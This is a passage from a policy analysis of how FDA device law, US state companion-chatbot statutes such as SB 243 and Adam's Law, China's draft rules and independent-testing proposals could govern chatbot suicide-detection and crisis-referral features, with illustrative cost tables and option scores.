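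- An unauthorised device brings an expected penalty of 30 for a detector alone or 80 for a whole assistant. This is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of enforcement.

| Rule | No detector | Unreviewed detector | Authorised detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| No device status | 50 | **45** | Not available |
| Device status for detection only | **50** | 75 | 60 |
| Device status for any assistant used in a crisis | 130 | 125 | **110** |

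The cheapest choice under each rule is in bold. If crisis features aren't classed as devices, the company keeps an unreviewed detector, much as the large companies do now. It can't seek authorisation, because the FDA doesn't authorise products that aren't devices.

If only detection counts as a device, the company drops its detector, even though an authorised one would reduce the cost of lawsuits. A legal duty to have a detector would reverse that choice if breaking that duty cost the company more than 10 a year. If enforcement were weak enough that the expected penalty fell below 5, the company would keep its unreviewed detector.

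If every assistant used in a crisis is a device, a company can no longer avoid device status by removing the detector. The company seeks authorisation, but device status more than doubles its costs. A company that earned less than 110 a year in that country would do better to leave, and many start-ups would leave.

The least certain assumption is that an unreviewed detector reduces the cost of lawsuits. The detector could also give plaintiffs evidence of what the company knew. If that evidence kept the cost of lawsuits at 45, the total would be 55, and the company would drop the detector even if it were not classed as a medical device.

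Pre-emption could also change the company's choice. Under the detection-only rule, if authorisation blocked lawsuits that would cost the company 11 a year, the cost of an authorised detector would fall from 60 to 49, and the company would apply. That saving would come at the expense of injured people, who could no longer sue. Cutting the cost of authorisation from 20 to 9 would lead to the same choice without blocking their lawsuits.

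## Comparing device law with other ways to regulate these features

Since November 2025, US states have begun requiring the makers of many chatbots to detect signs of suicide risk and refer users to help. These duties apply whether or not the product is a medical device.

### Whom the state laws cover

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), or SB 243, followed in January 2026. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve such laws by September, nine of which take effect in 2027. All twelve require a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to crisis services. More laws may follow, since the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*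 (2026) lists nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026.

SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses adapted to the user and is capable of meeting the user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The definition doesn't mention the company's purpose or claims, so a disclaimer that might help under device law is of little use here.

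General assistants probably fit this definition, although some evidence suggests otherwise. An analysis for the California Legislature contrasted general-use models such as ChatGPT with products like Replika and Character.ai, which are explicitly marketed as companions. SB 243 also excludes bots used only for customer service, productivity, research or similar tasks. But people use ChatGPT and Claude for many other things, and both can draw on earlier chats. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* warns that the definition could cover general-purpose chatbots because it is based on capability rather than intent.

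A second California law supports the broader reading. Adam's Law uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the law. It is named after Adam Raine, the teenager whose parents are suing OpenAI, so legislators are unlikely to have meant it to exclude ChatGPT.

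Oregon's narrower definition covers only systems designed to simulate companionship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics and keeping up a personal dialogue (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*). An assistant that rarely mentions feelings unless the user does could fall outside it. Colorado's definition is much broader and covers most chatbots that simulate human conversation, with exceptions for business tools and some other products.

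Small changes to these definitions can decide whether a large product is regulated. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to write state rules that exempt some of their key products.

### What companies must detect and report

Under SB 243, a company may not offer a companion chatbot unless the company has a crisis protocol and publishes its details. The protocol must refer anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Either a helpline banner or a chatbot trained to reliably give a hotline number would satisfy that duty. SB 243 doesn't require safety summaries or contact alerts.

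Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. Oregon and Washington also allow private lawsuits, but in Connecticut only the attorney general can enforce the duty to detect and refer.

SB 243 also requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but doesn't define them. Hanson writes in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* that she knows of no scalable, highly accurate or universally validated way to predict suicidal intent outside strict clinical settings. She also describes a test in which a chatbot treated a passive remark about death as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources. A company can't easily tell whether a court would accept a classifier that detects explicit statements well but misses passive ones.

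The requirement appears in SB 243's section on annual reports, not in its section on crisis protocols. It may be left over from an earlier draft. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, companies would have had to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts, which would have required a way to measure them. The final law requires companies to report only their protocols and the number of referrals they issued. The legislature also dropped a requirement for independent audits.

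The first California reports are due from July 2027, and readers will learn little from the number of referrals alone. If one company reports two million referrals and another 200,000, the first may have more users, more users at risk, or a classifier that flags too readily.

Colorado may do better. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, defines an evidence-based method as one that researchers have validated and tested for sensitivity and specificity, among other things. Companies would have to report the total number of conversations, the number of referrals, and the share of referrals that went to users who had actually expressed suicidal thoughts or shown a risk of self-harm. That share is in effect the positive predictive value (PPV).

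A company could improve its PPV by flagging only the most obvious cases. In the earlier example of a million users, a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity finds 1,350 of the 1,500 at-risk users and misses 150, with a PPV of about 12%. If the company raised the threshold until sensitivity fell to 30% and specificity rose to 99.99%, the detector would find 450 at-risk users, miss 1,050, and raise about 100 false alarms. Its PPV would rise to 82%.

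The Colorado draft partly guards against this. Companies would have to explain how they find and measure missed cases, and report their metrics and how these change over time. But they could choose the metrics, so the state should require an estimate of sensitivity.

The draft's examples of evidence-based methods are mostly clinical questionnaires, such as the Columbia scale. A questionnaire could help check a classifier's flags, but validating the questionnaire wouldn't validate software that reads ordinary conversation.

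The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* scheduled a revised draft for September and a hearing for 26 October, so the final wording may differ. The August version also needs a correction because it requires a report covering all of 2027 by 1 July of that year.

### Clinical best practices

The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) sets a more clinical standard if a user expresses a risk again after a referral. The company must then refer the user to mental health services in a way consistent with "clinical best practices and expertise". Oregon uses similar words for the extra help a chatbot must give someone who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts.

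This could push a company towards device status. A good clinician whose patient mentions suicide twice would ask about plans, judge the danger and agree on next steps. A chatbot that does the same assesses an individual's suicide risk, and the FDA could reasonably call that a contribution to diagnosis. Connecticut's wording gives companies more room to avoid device status, because its clinical standard applies to how the company refers the user and does not expressly cover assessment. But the law also lists "crisis intervention" among mental health services.

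Washington requires only "reasonable methods" for identifying suicidal thoughts and self-harm, including eating disorders. A company can comply without claiming that its software meets a clinical standard.

### Adam's Law and alerts to parents

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Adam's Law on 10 September 2026. Its main duties begin in July 2027 and apply to companies that let children use their chatbots, so they would mostly not apply to Claude.ai while Anthropic requires users to be adults.

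If a company determines that a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, the law requires it to notify the parent, give the child a direct way to connect to a crisis line, or do both. It can notify the parent if the accounts are linked and this wouldn't put the child at risk of serious harm. Lecher reports that companies will have to alert parents about a threat of self-harm, but they can provide the crisis line connection instead. OpenAI and Meta already send alerts to parents, and a panel like Gemini's might satisfy the crisis line option.

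The duty depends on the company's own determination that the danger is credible and imminent. A company that never assesses how immediate a threat is might never have to act on it, which gives companies a reason not to assess. The law still requires a crisis protocol and reasonable measures against harmful replies.

Other parts of Adam's Law resemble device regulation. A company must assess and reduce the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially changed chatbot, and large companies need independent audits from 2029. If a company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years. Unlike a device maker, it doesn't have to tell a regulator. The full audit reports are also confidential, although companies must publish summaries.

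Industry groups opposed the bill unless it was amended, arguing that it was too prescriptive, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. One group said it would impose disproportionate costs on start-ups. The final law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million from audits until 2032. This saves smaller companies the expense, but their chatbots can go unaudited until then even if many children use them.

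### The conflict with health-privacy law

To detect a crisis, a company has to create sensitive information about the user. Hanson points out that Washington's My Health My Data Act and Connecticut's privacy law protect inferences about a person's mental health, including those made by software. Both states now require chatbot companies to look for signs of suicide risk but restrict what they can do with the results.

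A company can reasonably argue that it must process a conversation to obey the chatbot law. That argument is strong for a banner that appears once and leaves no lasting record, but weaker if the company keeps the flag for months or uses the conversation to train its next classifier. Hanson adds that if users can withdraw consent, as a Vermont law allows, the training data may leave out the people whose conversations matter most.

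Limits on chatbot memory would affect safety summaries more than the other three functions, because the summaries carry signs of risk into later chats. In California, Adam's Law turns off a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations by default for children, but exempts information necessary for the child's safety. Other states could copy that exemption, with a limit on how long a company may keep the information.

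### Whether complying with one law is evidence under another

Anthropic publishes a protocol on suicide and self-harm that closely matches the requirements of California's SB 243, although it doesn't mention the law. The protocol explains how Anthropic detects risk and refers users to helplines. It also warns that Claude may not be suitable for minors, much as SB 243 requires.

In the protocol, Anthropic says it uses "evidence-based methods for evaluating the specificity and imminency of suicide risk", and on the same page it says Claude is "not intended to diagnose or treat any medical condition". A lawyer arguing that Anthropic runs a medical device would quote the first statement, and Anthropic's lawyers would quote the second.

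The conflict is smaller than it looks, because Anthropic's statement about evaluating risk concerns reports that reach the company outside its normal automated detection, for example from other users. If employees evaluate those reports, the evaluation is a human procedure, not a software function. Anthropic claims only that the automated system behind the banner recognises expressions of distress and other moments when support may help.

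Still, a state law can lead a company to publish evidence of intended use, because the FDA considers a company's claims and a product's design, and a published protocol describes both. If Colorado adopts its draft, companies will also have to report how often their referrals were correct and explain how they measure missed cases, much as the maker of a diagnostic test would.

A legal requirement may explain why a company built the detector, but it doesn't change what the detector is for. A carmaker that fits airbags only because the law demands them still intends them to protect people in a crash.

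Adam's Law gives companies a better argument that crisis features are not medical devices. It requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child, unless the chatbot is designed for that purpose and the FDA regulates it as a device. It also calls for companies to act when they determine that a child is in imminent danger of suicide. California's legislature therefore seems to regard detecting a crisis as different from diagnosing an illness. The FDA doesn't have to agree, but a court might hesitate to treat compliance with a state safety law as proof of a medical purpose.

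The FDA could remove most of the uncertainty by stating that it won't treat a protocol required by state law as sufficient evidence of intended use. It could still consider other evidence, such as a company's promise in an advertisement that its chatbot will assess users' suicide risk. Without such a statement from the FDA, companies have a reason to keep their published protocols vague.

Device status could also weaken the state laws, because pre-emption applies to state regulations as well as injury claims. If the FDA set special controls for suicide-risk detectors, a company could argue that Colorado's reporting rules no longer applied to its detector.

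### China's demand for human intervention

China has considered a much more demanding duty. In December 2025 its internet regulator published draft measures on AI services that imitate human personalities and interact with users emotionally. If a user explicitly proposed suicide or self-harm, a person would have to take over the conversation, and the company would have to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Companies would collect those contacts from children and older people at registration.

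The draft would have required something like a contact alert, which OpenAI makes optional for adults. The duty depended on how the service interacts with people, so it didn't matter whether the service had a medical purpose. The final text may differ, so companies should work from that.

Human takeover would be very hard to provide at ChatGPT's scale. Roughly 1.8 million people show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. If a trained person spent 30 minutes with each of them, OpenAI would need 900,000 hours of work a week, or 30,000 employees working 30 hours each. A company that couldn't hire that many people would be tempted to define an explicit statement as narrowly as possible. Mandatory contact with family is also dangerous for someone whose family is the cause of the crisis.

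### Treating companions as medical devices

At the FDA's November 2025 meeting, Sneha Dave of Generation Patient, which represents young people with chronic conditions, urged the agency to regulate AI companions as medical devices. She argued that they often act as mental health support without evidence that they are safe or effective.

Data & Society, a research institute, found that people regularly use language models as mental health tools, whatever the developers call them. Its *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* argues that open-ended conversation fits poorly with the traditional idea of intended use, and that a wellness label no longer matches the risk once a chatbot acts like a therapist. It recommends that the FDA adapt its frameworks, which is a more modest request than regulating every companion chatbot as a device.

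The most serious objection, which also applies to Gennari and Palmieri's indicators, is that a rule based on how people use chatbots could cover nearly every general assistant.

Supporters could reply that the rule need only cover functions that assess a particular person or deliver structured therapy, whatever the maker claims. That is a good answer, but such a rule would cover a contact alert and leave out most ordinary companionship, and companionship is what worries Generation Patient.

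### Minimum guardrails and independent tests

Max Ostermann and his colleagues in Dresden propose basic rules for every chatbot and medical device regulation for those that perform therapy-like functions, according to Healthcare in Europe's *AI chatbots for mental health*. General-purpose chatbots would have to state that they are not approved medical tools, avoid impersonating therapists, give only basic non-medical information, and guide people to professional support when they need it. Anyone could use simple, open-access tests to check whether a chatbot follows these rules.

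The group also suggests an independent "Guardian Angel" AI that would watch for dangerous conversations and warn the user or point them to support. This resembles the separate classifier behind a helpline banner, except that the chatbot company wouldn't control it. But because its main purpose would be to find people in psychological danger, it would be more likely than ChatGPT to count as a medical device. The group would need to explain who would pay for it and who would be responsible for its mistakes.

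Scholars from Stanford, the University of Texas at Austin and Carnegie Mellon proposed a more detailed testing system. In a December 2025 response to the FDA, Stanford HAI (2025) cited a survey in which 24% of 2,000 American adults reported using language models for mental health. The group made six recommendations:

- clinicians should help to develop better benchmarks;
- companies should let researchers test the versions of chatbots that the public uses;
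- companies should report their safety protocols and test results;
- a trusted third party should evaluate the chatbots;
- companies should designate separate products for therapy;
- chatbots should not flatter users excessively or encourage emotional dependence.

The recommendation on access addresses a serious weakness of current tests. Researchers usually test a model through an interface meant for developers, but the public version may have memory, a chosen personality and different instructions. A good score on the developer version may therefore be a poor guide to what a suicidal user would see.

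The group cites a US government programme on facial recognition as a model for the third-party evaluator. Companies submit their software to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs the tests itself. A similar body could send simulated crises to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini after every major update and publish the results. The group calls SB 243's reports a step in the right direction but wants them standardised and available to researchers.

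Companies could train their chatbots to pass the tests without making the chatbots safer for real people. The evaluator could make this harder by keeping some test cases secret and replacing them regularly.

Designating a separate therapy product would do little for people who reach a crisis while using a general chatbot. It would help someone who seeks treatment, but a person who becomes suicidal while asking for help with homework won't switch to another product. A company could automatically move the conversation to a safer version, as OpenAI already does with some sensitive chats, but it would first have to recognise the crisis.

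### Keeping wellness products outside device law

Slingshot AI, which makes the wellness chatbot Ash, asked the FDA to leave such products alone. Its psychologist, Thomas Hull, told the FDA's advisers that people turn to AI because they can't get enough mental health care, and that well-designed chatbots can help them at low risk. He argued that the agency's existing frameworks address the major risks. When asked how Slingshot separates wellness from medicine, he pointed to repeated notices that Ash can't diagnose and that users must use it alongside professional care.

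Slingshot has an obvious commercial interest in this outcome, but its concern about access is reasonable after Woebot's closure.

Zuckerman's objection to the wellness category applies here, because notices can't detect when a user's ordinary stress has become a crisis. Hull could reply that Ash's safeguards would respond. In that case, someone outside the company should check those safeguards, even if the rest of Ash remains a wellness product.

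### Leniency in return for published results

The FDA could also offer not to enforce device rules against a crisis feature as long as the company met published conditions. No regulator has offered this for crisis features, but the FDA's TEMPO pilot is based on a similar idea.

Sensible conditions would be:

- clinicians chosen by an outside body measure the detector's sensitivity and PPV, by age group and language;
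- the company publishes all the results, including bad ones;
- it reports deaths and serious failures to the FDA on the same schedule as a device maker;
- it repeats the tests after a major change to the detector or the default model;
- it runs a shadow test of any new contact alert before it sends real messages;
- it doesn't claim that the feature diagnoses or treats anyone.

This bargain would reduce the incentive to abandon detection. In the earlier invented figures, a company with no detector lost 50 million dollars a year, while one with an unreviewed detector and no device penalty lost 45 million. The company would keep its detector as long as meeting the conditions cost less than this 5 million difference.

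Companies might decline the FDA's offer of leniency. The FDA can promise leniency only where device law might otherwise apply, and a trained reply probably isn't a device. For contact alerts, the law is uncertain enough to make the promise valuable. The FDA could also withdraw its policy later, so a company that had invested in meeting the conditions would want reasonable notice.

A safe harbour, which is legal protection for companies that meet set conditions, would be more certain but would need legislation. Hanson wants policymakers to clarify safe harbours for companies trying to protect both safety and privacy. A broad version that blocked injury lawsuits would be a mistake, because publishing a miss rate doesn't compensate the family of someone the detector missed.

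A narrower version would protect only measurement. Courts could refuse to admit a company's published miss rate as proof of fault, while families could still use their relative's conversations and the company's other conduct as evidence. US courts already apply a similar rule to repairs made after an accident, partly so that owners aren't afraid to fix a dangerous staircase. Families would lose some useful evidence, but without the protection the company might never produce it.

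### Scoring the options for each function

The table gives each option a score from 0 (poor) to 2 (good) on five criteria. These are judgements, not measurements.

- **Evidence:** 2 means that outsiders check results from real users; 1 means simulated tests or the company's own figures.
- **Updates:** 2 means that the company can improve the feature without waiting for approval.
- **Harm reports:** 2 means that the company must report deaths and serious failures to a regulator.
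- **Will to detect:** 2 means that the option gives companies a strong reason to look for people at risk.
- **Coverage:** 2 means that the option clearly reaches assistants whose makers make no health claims.

"Device review" means current US device law, with the FDA enforcing it against any function that qualifies as a device. "State duties" means SB 243 and Colorado's draft reporting rules. "Independent tests" means the Dresden guardrails and Stanford HAI's evaluator.

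| Function | Option | Evidence | Updates | Harm reports | Will to detect | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained reply | Device review | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| | State duties | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| | Independent tests | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| | Conditional leniency | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Helpline banner | Device review | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| | State duties | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| | Independent tests | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
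| | Conditional leniency | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety summary | Device review | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| | State duties | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| | Independent tests | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| | Conditional leniency | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Contact alert | Device review | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| | State duties | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| | Independent tests | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| | Conditional leniency | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

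Slingshot's preferred option is to leave the products outside device law. If no other rule applied, this option would score the same for every function: 2 for updates, 1 for the will to detect (because lawsuits would remain), and 0 for everything else.

The scores shouldn't be added up, because a 0 for coverage can make an option's other scores irrelevant. Device review would demand excellent evidence about a trained reply, but the FDA probably can't require that review under current law. State duties and independent tests are weaker on evidence but would cover ChatGPT.

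State duties are nearly enough for the banner. Companies can update it quickly, users can usually dismiss a false alarm with one click, and Colorado's draft would show how often referrals are mistaken. The main gap is that companies don't have to estimate how many people the banner misses.

No option suits safety summaries well. The options that would require reports of harm probably don't cover these summaries, and the state laws hardly mention them. An independent evaluator could at least test whether a warning sign in one simulated chat makes the chatbot more careful in the next. States could also give users the right to see and correct their own summaries.

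The case for conditional leniency is strongest for contact alerts. Simulated tests can't show what happens after a friend receives a message, and California's law lets a company choose an alert without proving that alerts help. Device review would produce better evidence before launch, but it might lead companies to stop looking for people at risk. If companies rejected or broke the conditions for leniency, the FDA would have a good reason to enforce device law against alerts that qualify as devices.
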